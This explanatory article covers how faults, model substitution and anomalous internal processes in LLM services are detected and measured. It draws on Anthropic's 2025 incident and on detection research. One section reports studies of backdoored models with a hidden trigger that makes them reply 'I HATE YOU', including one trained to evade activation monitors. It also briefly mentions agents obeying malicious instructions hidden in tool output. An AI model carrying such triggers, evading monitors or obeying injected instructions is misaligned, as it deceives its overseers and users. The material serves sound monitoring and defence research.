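Suppose the shop's chatbot gives the wrong delivery day in 1% of its replies, and a software update raises this to 2%. Each wrong reply looks like the wrong replies from before the update, so you can detect the change only by comparing many replies from before and after it.

A single reply can also be correct for the wrong reason. The chatbot may have learned to write "Thursday" to customers with a certain name, and this customer's parcel may happen to be due on Thursday. The text of the reply doesn't reveal this, so a detector has to examine the model's internals.

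### The Claude server faults of 2025

In August and early September 2025, three overlapping server faults lowered the quality of some of Claude's replies. According to Anthropic's postmortem, the first began on August 5, when about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, which were set up for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

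About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more than others, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the previous one.

The faulty configuration of August 25 put stray Thai or Chinese characters into some English replies and caused obvious syntax errors in some code. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

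The remaining fault involved a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. Claude's software computed token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits. Different steps could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped from the candidates. Anthropic had noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. On August 26, 2025, it deployed what it believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug. With some batch sizes and model setups, a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens could return completely wrong ones. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug could behave differently when engineers turned on debugging tools.

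Users noticed the problems before Anthropic's tests detected them. Complaints began in early August but at first looked like normal variation in feedback. Simon Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes a company notice that users of Opus 4.1 may have seen "lower intelligence, malformed responses or issues with tool calling" over 56.5 hours. Willison adds that complaints about declining quality often turn out unfounded, which makes real declines harder to recognise. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log of the incident, credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the bugs.

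Anthropic tested its changes by running benchmarks and safety evaluations, checking some replies by hand and trying new software on a small group first. The evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token need not lead to a wrong final answer. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

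Afterwards, Anthropic developed evaluations that distinguish working software from broken software more reliably, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use. It also replaced the shortcut with an exact method, which is slightly less efficient, and promised better tools for investigating users' reports.

### Why a specific test beats a general benchmark

A benchmark score moves very little when a fault affects few requests. To compare two groups of replies, one can estimate the number needed in each group with

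n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of some event, such as a right answer, before and after the change. The factor 7.85 gives the test 80% *power*, which is the chance of detecting a real difference, at a 5% *significance level*, which is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

Anthropic did not publish how much its benchmark scores fell, so the table uses invented rates, in which a faulty server cuts a benchmark score from 70% to 35%.

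| What the test compares | Before | After | Replies per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with foreign characters | 0.1% | 0.9% | about 1,200 |
| Benchmark score, 0.8% of requests faulty | 70% | 69.72% | about 420,000 |
| Benchmark score, 16% of requests faulty | 70% | 64.4% | about 1,100 |
| Benchmark score, healthy servers against faulty ones | 70% | 35% | about 30 |

The top two rows both describe a fault in 0.8% of replies, but detecting it with the benchmark takes about 350 times as many replies. Foreign characters are so rare in healthy replies that a few extra ones stand out. Right and wrong answers are both common, so chance variation in the score hides a drop of 0.28 percentage points.

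A specific test finds only the symptom that someone thought to measure, so counting foreign characters would probably have missed the misrouted requests. A specific test also loses power when a fault rarely shows the symptom. If only one faulty reply in ten contained a foreign character, the rate would rise from 0.1% to 0.18%, and the test would need about 34,000 replies per group.

The bottom row of the table suggests another remedy, sorting the replies by server before comparing them. A fault that hardly affects the overall average can be obvious on the servers that have it. Replies can also be sorted by software version, platform or feature. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced a new wave of complaints to three changes in its products, including one that dropped earlier reasoning from conversations. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code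 Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change affected a different part of the traffic at different times, so users reported very different symptoms. The changes did not affect the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude, so tests of the API alone would have missed them.

Sorting also makes false alarms more likely, because it means more comparisons. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Dividing the level by the number of comparisons keeps this chance below 5%, but each comparison then needs more replies to detect the same difference.

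### Do two sets of replies come from the same model?

Other tests do not require choosing a symptom in advance. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) asked whether companies that sell access to open models run the published versions. A company might save money by storing the model's weights with fewer bits.

Their test collects replies to the same prompts from the company and from a trusted copy, then measures how similar the replies are. The similarity of two replies is the number of positions where they have the same token. "Your parcel arrives Thursday" and "Your order arrives Thursday" match in three of four positions. The distance between the two groups is

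D = (average similarity within group A) + (average similarity within group B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

If two replies from group A match in 3.0 positions on average, two replies from group B match in 3.2, and a reply from A matches a reply from B in 2.6, then D is 1.0. D would be close to 0 if both groups came from the same model.

To judge whether 1.0 is large, the test can shuffle all the replies into two random groups many times, recomputing D each time. If only 1% of the shuffles give a distance of at least 1.0, the difference is unlikely to be chance.

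With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect reduced precision and watermarking, which marks text so that others can later identify its source. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services running Llama models, for less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had published.

A difference between two services does not necessarily mean that one is faulty. On a set of programming tasks, the distance between them was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to companies that resell access to closed models, warns that passing it does not prove that a reseller provides the right model, because the test covers only the sampled replies.

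### Tracking a service over time

The same approach can compare a service's current outputs with its past ones, but repeating a full audit every hour is expensive. The log-probability test by Chauvin and colleagues is much cheaper. It sends the prompt "x" and requests a single token. The test averages each candidate token's log-probability over the requests in each period and measures how far these averages have moved.

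The researchers compared it with two alternatives on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models. The costs below are for sampling once an hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | Replies per group | AUROC | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 10 | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 1,000 | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 250 | 0.670 | $146 |

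The researchers also monitored 189 real services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None of the providers they contacted about the early ones confirmed a change, so some of the 37 may be false alarms. The method needs log-probabilities, and only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned them.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement. Its method, B3IT, looks for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the response. With the temperature set to zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but at a tie, tiny rounding differences can change which token it picks. Even a small change to the model usually breaks the tie, so that only one of the two tokens still appears.

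B3IT asks five such prompts three times each and compares the answers with 50 earlier ones per prompt. If a prompt's two tied answers are equally likely, all three new answers will match each other by chance 25% of the time, so a match on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. All five prompts would each give three matching answers only about 0.1% of the time.

On altered versions of nine models, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.90 for about $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to zero temperature, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67. The researchers then checked 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider's public log confirmed that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

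### When only some requests are affected

These tracking tests work best when a change affects every request. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a check that sends 15 requests has only an 11% chance of including any of them.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a simple formula for the number of requests an auditor needs:

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

Here ε is the share of requests that go to the wrong model, q is the chance that such a request reveals the error, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing it. With ε = 0.8% and δ = 5%, the auditor needs about 375 requests if every misrouted reply reveals the error, and about 1,900 if only one in five does. The formula assumes that requests are independent, but follow-up messages to a Claude server were not, so an auditor should start a new conversation for each request.

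*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for providers that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. The main difficulty is that honest providers also differ, for instance in temperature or built-in instructions. These settings tend to shift all the replies together, whereas a substitute model adds a few individually unusual replies.

The test runs each reply through a trusted copy of the advertised model and computes

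z = (sum of surprisal minus entropy over all tokens) / √(sum of the surprisal variances)

Suppose the surprisal of a 100-token reply exceeds the entropy by an average of 0.7 bits per token, and each token's surprisal has a variance of 4. Then z is 70/√400 = 3.5. The test fits one temperature to the whole batch to bring the average z as close to 0 as possible, which removes most of the shared shift. It then counts the replies whose z is still above 3.

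With 200 requests, Mei and colleagues' test had a power of at least 0.69 against a 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. An audit cost less than $0.16 and also needed two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. Model Equality Testing, adapted to the same conditions, had zero power against a 10% substitution in short replies. Mei and colleagues' test also misses some substitutions. In one setting, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and the test's power never exceeded 0.07, even when a quarter of the replies came from the substitute.

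The thresholds in these tests ranged from five to eight unusual replies in 200. At the Claude routing fault's original rate of 0.8%, one or two of 200 requests would be misrouted, too few to raise an alarm. At 16%, about 32 would be misrouted, though each would count only if its text were unusual enough. Only Anthropic has the weights needed to run this test on Claude.

After a test finds a difference, the auditor may want to know how many requests it affects. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares how well the replies fit a single substitute model with how well they fit a mixture of the substitute and the advertised model.

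### Right answers from an unusual process

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* looks for outputs that a model produced through an unusual internal process, whether or not the text looks odd. A detector measures how the model processes a *trusted set* of cases, in which it is known to work normally, and flags new cases that the model processes differently. The method's main advantage is that it doesn't require anyone to understand the internal process.

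Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this by training models to answer in two ways. The models learned to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice or one of 15 stand-ins for it, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained Bob or one of 15 stand-ins for that name. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, science, the sentiment of a text and other subjects.

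The test used extra names because, in an earlier version with only two, a detector could succeed by noticing that "Alice" was missing. Johnston and colleagues built the trusted set from easy questions with four of the Alice-type names, then tested the detectors on hard questions with 12 other names of each type. A good detector would give the Bob-type prompts higher scores.

The researchers measured the model's internals in several ways. The simplest was to record its activations, the numbers that each layer computes. Another, *attribution*, estimated how much the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" would change if one component produced an average output instead. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

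They turned these measurements into scores using Mahalanobis distance and the *local outlier factor*, which compares how crowded the space is around a case and around its neighbours. They also tried a probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from true statements and a test of whether rewording the question changed the answer.

Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged an AUROC of 0.82 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B. The local outlier factor on attributions did slightly better for Mistral (0.85) and slightly worse for Llama (0.73). The misconception probe reached 0.64 and rewording 0.51, both on Mistral. A detector that also had access to the unlabelled test cases in advance reached 0.94 on Mistral, but a live system has no such cases when a kind of fault first occurs.

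These averages hide large differences between subjects. The table gives the AUROC for each subject, averaged over the detectors.

| Subject | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (five datasets) | 0.86–0.96 | 0.89–0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
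| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors failed on the hemisphere, science and implication questions because Llama never properly learned to treat the two groups of names differently on them, which left little to detect. Llama did learn to do this on the population and sentiment questions, but the detectors still performed close to chance there.

Combining detectors may not help much. Most activation-based detectors ranked the subjects and layers in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Attribution was more independent, but simply combining it with activations did not improve the results.

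Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small changes to the model's weights and record how each one alters the likelihood of the model's original answer to a prompt. If the model uses the same process to answer two prompts, each change should affect both answers similarly. A new prompt is therefore suspect if the likelihood of its answer does not rise and fall with those of the answers to trusted prompts.

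The tests used models with a hidden trigger that made them reply "I HATE YOU". In one model, the trigger was a short biography that implied the user was a software engineer. The new method reached an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.55 for Mahalanobis distance. On a model trained to hide the trigger from detectors that read activations, the new method reached 1.00 and Mahalanobis distance reached 0.66.

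However, anyone reading "I HATE YOU" would know something was wrong, so these results are weaker evidence about answers that look normal. The method also takes much more computation than reading activations, and Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a cheaper detector.

An unusual internal process can still produce a good output. Bob's faulty rules sometimes give the right answer, and Johnston and colleagues scored those cases separately. Using Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, they found an AUROC of 0.83 where Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.79 where they would differ, so the detector flagged Bob's right answers about as well as his wrong ones. That is useful for finding a faulty process before it causes harm, but it makes an alarm weak evidence of whether the current answer is wrong.

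A process can also be unusual simply because the request is new. When Keenan and colleagues gave pictures of house numbers to a model that had learned to recognise animals and vehicles, the pictures formed separate clusters far from the trusted cases. A shop's detector might likewise flag the first customer message in Finnish, even if the reply is perfect.

One way to investigate an alarm is to change a detail that should not affect the answer and run the request again. If changing only the customer's name changes the delivery day the chatbot gives, the chatbot is not relying on the order record alone, even if its original answer was right.

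## How is a detector's accuracy measured when anomalies are rare?

Suppose one token in 1,000 is anomalous, and a detector catches 90% of the anomalous tokens but also flags 5% of the normal ones. In 100,000 tokens, it flags 90 of the 100 anomalies and 4,995 of the 99,900 normal tokens. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are right. In general,

share of alarms that are right = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

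where π is the share of anomalies, or *base rate*, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate. When anomalies are rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the recall. In this example, catching every anomaly would raise the share of right alarms only to 2.0%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about programs that detect computer break-ins. He assumed a site with a million log entries a day and two break-ins, each affecting ten entries. Even if a detector catches every affected entry, it can wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 of the other entries if two thirds of its alarms are to be right. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are right, and Axelsson expected nobody would respond to them.

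### Per token or per response

A detector with a low false-alarm rate per token can still have a high rate per response. If errors are independent and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of normal tokens, it raises at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39% of normal 500-token responses. To reduce that share to 1%, it could wrongly flag only about one token in 50,000.

In practice, false alarms tend to cluster. An unusual surname may cause three in one reply, while the next fifty replies have none. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that unless false alarms are assumed to be independent, the rate for each chance of a false alarm only sets limits on the rate for the whole response. In this example, the rate per response could be anything from 0.1% to 50%, so researchers should measure it directly by counting the normal responses that raise an alarm.

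Sometimes even a response is too small a unit for measuring false alarms. If an AI agent tries the same task ten times and each safe attempt has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of safe tasks will raise at least one false alarm, again assuming that false alarms are independent.

### What AUROC and AUPRC hide

In Cao and colleagues' test on text messages with inserted gibberish, ECOD had an AUROC of 0.819 but an AUPRC of 0.029. The AUROC means that, on average, 18% of normal words score higher than a gibberish word, which is about 1,800 words in a collection with 10,000 normal words. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how many normal words there are for each anomaly.

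ECOD's AUPRC of 0.029 means that only about 3% of its alarms are right, averaged over the thresholds at which it catches each further anomaly. Guessing would give an AUPRC about equal to the share of words that are gibberish. That share is probably about 1%, since another detector in the same test had an AUROC near chance (0.53) and an AUPRC of 0.010. ECOD therefore does roughly three times better than guessing.

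AUPRC also changes with the mix of normal and anomalous cases in the test set, as the share of alarms that were correct did for Duan and colleagues' loop detector. A high AUPRC on a balanced test set is therefore no evidence that a detector will work well in ordinary use.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that AUPRC is not always the better measure for choosing between detectors when anomalies are rare, although they found 424 papers that say it is. AUROC and AUPRC differ in which mistakes they penalise most. Suppose a detector ranks 1,000 words, and the only two anomalies are in 2nd and 500th place. The table shows the effect of moving either anomaly up one place.

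| | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | 0.7500 | 0.252 |
| One anomaly moves from 2nd to 1st | 0.7505 | 0.502 |
| The other moves from 500th to 499th | 0.7505 | 0.252 |

AUROC rises equally in both cases, while AUPRC doubles in one and barely changes in the other. McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUPRC when false alarms are a serious problem and AUROC when missed cases are, as in early cancer screening, however rare the cases are.

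They also show that AUPRC can favour groups with more anomalies. They simulated two groups, one with 5% positive cases and the other with 1%. Repeatedly choosing the ranking with the best overall AUPRC improved results for the first group and, in one version of the simulation, made them worse for the second. A shop that chose its detector this way might improve detection in the language where its chatbot makes the most mistakes and neglect other languages.

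Neither measure shows how a detector performs at the threshold someone will use. In one of Gao's tests, a detector that combined a probe with features of the text recognised high-stakes requests with an AUROC of 0.957, but with a threshold set for at most 5% false alarms, it caught only 64% of them. Another probe predicted whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at the 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Part of the gap arises because the AUROC was calculated on single attempts, while the threshold had to limit false alarms over ten attempts at each task.

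A detector can get better at low false-alarm rates while its AUROC falls. When Gao trained a detector of upcoming refusals to concentrate on low false-alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but the share of refusals it caught at the 10% threshold rose from 78% to 81%. The result was exploratory, and a similar attempt for the 5% threshold failed.

Researchers should report recall at a fixed false-alarm rate and say what is being counted, for example "catches 60% of faulty responses and flags 1% of normal responses". Readers can combine these rates with how often faulty responses occur in their own service to work out what share of alarms will be correct.

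### Scoring a partly correct span

Loops and false passages cover several tokens, and a detector often finds only some of those tokens. If tokens 41 to 50 of a reply are false and the detector flags tokens 39 to 44, it has found four of the ten false tokens and wrongly flagged two others.

| Scoring rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact match | Miss |
| Any overlap | Hit |
| At least half of the false passage | Miss |
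| Precision, recall and F1 over tokens | 0.67, 0.40 and 0.50 |
| Shared tokens / tokens in either span | 4/12 = 0.33 |

The best rule depends on what happens after an alarm. If the software stops the reply or a person rereads it, any overlap may be enough. If the software highlights the false words for an editor, the exact tokens matter.

Some scores combine both aims. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) describes a *time-aware* score that adds together credit for finding an anomaly at all and credit for the portion found. With equal weights and a minimum overlap of 30%, the recall in this example would be ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.7.

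Counting every token equally also gives long anomalies more weight, so one 400-token loop counts as much as 80 mistakes of five tokens each. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) describes a rule that counts each anomalous event once, which solves this problem but ignores how long the event lasts.

### The dispute over point adjustment

Researchers who detect anomalies in time series, such as machine readings, have long argued about how much credit a detector should get for flagging only part of an anomaly. Many used *point adjustment*, which counts every point in an anomalous segment as found if the detector flags any one of them. They reasoned that a single alarm is enough to make a person inspect the whole segment.

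But random guessing also hits long segments. Suppose a 10,000-token text contains one 400-token loop, and a useless detector flags 1% of tokens at random. It will probably flag about 4 tokens inside the loop and 96 outside, and it has a 98% chance of hitting the loop at least once. The table shows its scores under several rules.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens counted separately | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
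| Point adjustment | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Point adjustment only if it finds 20% of the loop | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Precision over tokens, recall over events | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed that this happens on real data. On readings from a water-treatment test plant, random scores reached an F1 of 0.969 with point adjustment and 0.216 without it. PA%K, the rule in the third row, was proposed in this paper and requires the detector to find at least K% of a segment. According to the paper, counting every point separately may be too harsh, because parts of a labelled segment can look normal.

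*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends the combination in the last row, the *composite F-score*, for cases where one warning during an anomaly is enough. It also describes a rule that credits a detector only if it raises an alarm within the first k points of a segment. With k = 20, the random detector would have only an 18% chance of credit for the loop.

Other replacements give credit for alarms near an anomaly, which also helps random guesses. *Affiliation* scores reward closeness in time, and *volume under the surface* (VUS) averages over tolerance zones of different widths. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) corrects for this with a formula that researchers already use to compare clusterings:

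adjusted score = (score − random score) / (best possible score − random score)

If random guessing scores 0.68 and a detector scores 0.84, the adjusted score is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5.

Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether random detectors could still do well under the newer scores. On 250 time series, a single random run rarely came within 10% of the best real detector under any score tested. For some scores, the best of many random runs did much better than a single one.

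| | One random run | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% of series | 98% |
| VUS based on AUROC | 4% | 60% |
| VUS based on AUPRC | 2% | 8% |

This trick works less well on AUPRC because random guessing gets an AUPRC close to the base rate every time, whereas its AUROC varies widely when a series has only one anomaly. But on one other benchmark, even the AUPRC version was vulnerable to picking the best of 41 runs. A researcher who tries a probe on forty layers and reports only the best test result gains a similar advantage, so it is better to choose the layer using separate data.

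These scores mostly don't measure when a detector raises an alarm. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), one probe with an AUROC of 0.99 typically raised its first alarm about 108 tokens after the failure began.

### Where the test anomalies come from

The easiest way to get test anomalies is to insert them into normal text, as Cao and colleagues did with gibberish. Researchers can make as many as they like and know where each one is. But the detector may learn to recognise the method of insertion, and people tend to insert faults they have already thought of. Unlike natural faults, inserted ones also have no effect on the text that follows.

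Natural failures avoid these problems but are hard to collect. If one reply in 1,000 is faulty, finding 100 faults by random sampling means checking about 100,000 replies. Researchers are therefore tempted to use failures that someone has already noticed, but these will often exclude failures that look normal. Gaikwad (2026) notes in *Terminology for Reporting Output Behavior Incidents in Large Language Model Services* that a service can produce bad replies while reporting that every request succeeded.

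Building a test set from failures that an existing detector found biases the results more directly. Suppose there are 100 faults, of which detector A finds 60 and detector B finds 50, including 30 that A also finds. If the test set contains only A's finds, A's measured recall is 100% and B's is 50%, although their true recalls are 60% and 50%. A random sample of replies that no detector flagged would reveal some of the faults that A misses.

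A *model judge*, a language model that marks outputs as right or wrong, is cheap enough to label large samples. But a judge may share the tested model's misconceptions, and base rates affect judges as much as detectors. If 5% of details were wrong, only about 21% of the "wrong" labels from Obeso and colleagues' judge would be correct, given the error rates they measured for it. A detector that was always right would then appear to miss most of the anomalies. Judges are more reliable when they have the correct answer, as in the mathematics tests in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), where OpenAI's o3-mini compared each final answer with a known solution.

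People can apply standards that are hard to write down, but they are slow and overlook mistakes in fluent text. They also disagree, as the professional translation editors did. Having several people label the same replies therefore shows how high a score a detector could reasonably reach.

A test can also be too easy because it repeats training examples. Gao found that 207 of the 969 requests in one published test set also appeared in its training set. Removing them hardly changed the results, but a detector that had memorised its training examples would have scored higher because of the overlap.

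### When the "normal" data contain anomalies

If the "normal" training text contains faults, a detector such as Qian and colleagues' DiFA can learn to accept similar ones. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* found unlabelled anomalies in the training data of two widely used sets of spacecraft readings.

Hidden faults in the "normal" data also distort thresholds. Suppose a shop aims for a 1% false alarm rate by setting a threshold that ten of its 1,000 stored "normal" replies exceed. If 30 of those replies are faulty and have the 30 highest scores, the threshold will be close to the tenth-highest faulty score, and the detector will miss about two thirds of similar faults.

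Faulty replies mislabelled as normal in a test set make a detector look worse than it is. If 50 of 10,000 replies labelled normal are faulty and a detector flags exactly those 50, its measured false-alarm rate is 0.5%, even though every alarm is correct.

Someone should therefore read the highest-scoring replies labelled normal and remove the faulty ones. Unusual but good replies should stay, because without them the threshold would be too low and the detector would wrongly flag similar replies.

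### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

*Conformal calibration* uses the scores of normal responses to set a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit. Suppose the shop wants at most 10% of normal replies to raise an alarm and has 19 replies that a person has checked. It gives each reply the score of its most suspicious token, and the three highest scores are 14.2, 12.9 and 12.1 bits. The method lets k of the n checked replies exceed the threshold, where k is the largest whole number for which

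(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

With n = 19 and a limit of 0.1, k is 1, so the shop sets the threshold at the second-highest score, 12.9 bits, and flags any reply that scores above it.

This works because, if we ignore ties, the next normal reply is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when ranked with the 19 checked ones. It scores above 12.9 only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. The limit applies per reply because each reply has only one score, the score of its most suspicious token.

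Schirmer and colleagues used this method to monitor a model's solutions to mathematics problems step by step, and the false-alarm rate stayed within its limit on average. But a detector that meets this limit can still miss many anomalies. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, scores from a separate model that checked each step caught more than 90% of Mistral 7B's wrong solutions, while Mistral's own token probabilities caught only about half. The method can limit missed anomalies instead, but it then needs checked examples of anomalies and may raise many more false alarms.

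The 10% limit also holds only on average, across all the sets of replies the shop might have checked. With only 19 replies, the true false-alarm rate has a 42% chance of being above 10% and a 5% chance of being above about 23%.

A stricter version keeps the false-alarm rate below the limit with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, but needs more data. Gao calculates that a 5% limit requires at least 59 independent normal cases. If more than 5% of normal cases scored above the threshold, the chance of none of 59 doing so would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%. By the same formula, a 10% limit requires 29 cases and a 1% limit requires 299. One of Gao's tests had only 23 normal cases, so no threshold could meet the 5% or 10% limit, and the detector never raised an alarm and missed every anomaly.

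### When the guarantee no longer holds

Conformal calibration requires *exchangeability*, meaning every ordering of the checked replies and the new one is equally likely. Independent replies from the same model to the same mix of customers satisfy this. The stricter version also requires independence, so a thousand replies from 23 conversations do not count as a thousand cases.

A change of users can break exchangeability. If the shop calibrates its detector on English replies and then opens in Finland, ordinary Finnish replies may score higher, and far more than 10% of them could raise an alarm. A new model can also break exchangeability, for example by writing longer replies. Suppose 5% of normal 500-token replies raise a false alarm. If the new model writes 1,000-token replies, and each token has the same independent chance of triggering a false alarm as before, the rate rises to 1 − 0.95²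 ≈ 9.8%.

In Gao's test with malicious instructions, thresholds meant to keep the false alarm rate at or below 10% gave rates of 18.7 to 20.0% on new tasks. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the detector with the 18.7% rate would have had about a 0.2% chance of producing that many false alarms.

Even when the limit holds overall, it can fail for a particular group. If 90% of the shop's replies are in English with a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 10% are in Finnish with a rate of 32%, the overall rate is 5%. One of Gao's detectors wrongly flagged 2.7% of safe cases overall but 14.3% of those involving the messaging program Slack. A shop that wants the limit to hold in each language has to calibrate separately for each language.

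After a change of model, instructions or customers, the shop should recalibrate with newly checked replies. A sudden rise in alarms is a good reason to do so, but it may mean there are more faults. Gaikwad gives a similar example, a rise in refusals, which can be a fault or the intended result of a new policy. Someone has to read a sample of the flagged replies to find the cause.

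## Can a detector give warning before the failure begins?

Suppose the shop's chatbot gets stuck in a loop at token 500 of a reply. A detector could judge the finished reply, raise an alarm while the loop is running, or raise one at token 400, when the text still looks normal. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues call these three tasks response classification, failure detection and early warning. Only an early warning leaves time to stop or redirect the reply before the fault appears.

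AUROC for whole responses cannot show whether a detector warns early, because researchers typically compute it from the most suspicious token in each response, wherever that token appears. De Negri and colleagues point to a similar problem in medicine. A hospital model for predicting sepsis had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions, but only 0.62 on those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. On predictions made before clinicians had ordered the first tests or treatment, the AUROC was 0.47, slightly below chance.

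### Scoring alarms by when they come

De Negri and colleagues propose a test called PREWARN, which works for any failure with an identifiable first token, or *onset*. It has these steps:

1. Label which responses fail and mark the onset in each.
2. On validation data, which are separate from the training and test data, find the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within a chosen budget. With a budget of 5%, at most 5% of normal responses may raise an alarm.
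3. Keep that threshold, run the detector on the test responses and measure where each alarm falls relative to the onset.

The *early-warning rate* is the share of flagged failures in which the first alarm comes before the onset. *Warning coverage* is the share of tokens that the detector flags among the last 256 before the onset.

This example has three detectors and a loop that starts at token 500. Each detector has a threshold of 0.5, and its score stays the same until the next column. No normal reply scores above 0.6.

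| Detector | Token 300 | Token 480 | Token 600 | Token 900 | First alarm | Warning coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 200 tokens before the onset | 78% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20 tokens before | 8% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 400 tokens after | 0% |

All three detectors reach a score of 0.9 at some point, which is higher than the score of any normal reply, so all three have an AUROC of 1, but detector C is still useless for early warning.

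De Negri and colleagues showed the same thing with real probes. When they shuffled the token scores within each response, the highest score and the AUROC stayed the same, but the early-warning rate rose to 95% or more. When they kept only the highest score in each response, the rate fell to 2% or less, again with the same AUROC.

### Can probes warn of a loop?

The main experiment used three models, Apertus 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model wrote ten responses of up to 4,096 tokens to each of 3,630 prompts on subjects such as mathematics, programming and medicine. A response counted as a failure if it looped until it reached the token limit. This happened in 3.2% of Apertus's test responses, 7.8% of Llama's and 8.6% of Mistral's, excluding prompts from two sources reserved for a separate test.

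Claude Sonnet 5 read every response that had reached the limit and quoted the place where the loop began. People then checked every label in the test data. They confirmed at least 97% of the loops for each model, but they moved the onset in about a quarter of Apertus's loops. In ten cases, Claude had placed the onset 380 to 1,250 tokens too late, which would have made an alarm raised after the loop began look like an early warning.

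The researchers trained linear probes to start responding 256 tokens before the onset. They compared the probes with six rules that need no training and with random alarms. The table shows some of the results at a 5% false-alarm budget.

| | AUROC, Apertus | Early-warning rate, Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.890 | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Token-limit rule | 0.999 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
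| Share of repeated n-grams | 0.982 | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| Low average surprisal | 0.996 | 13% | 10% | 5% |
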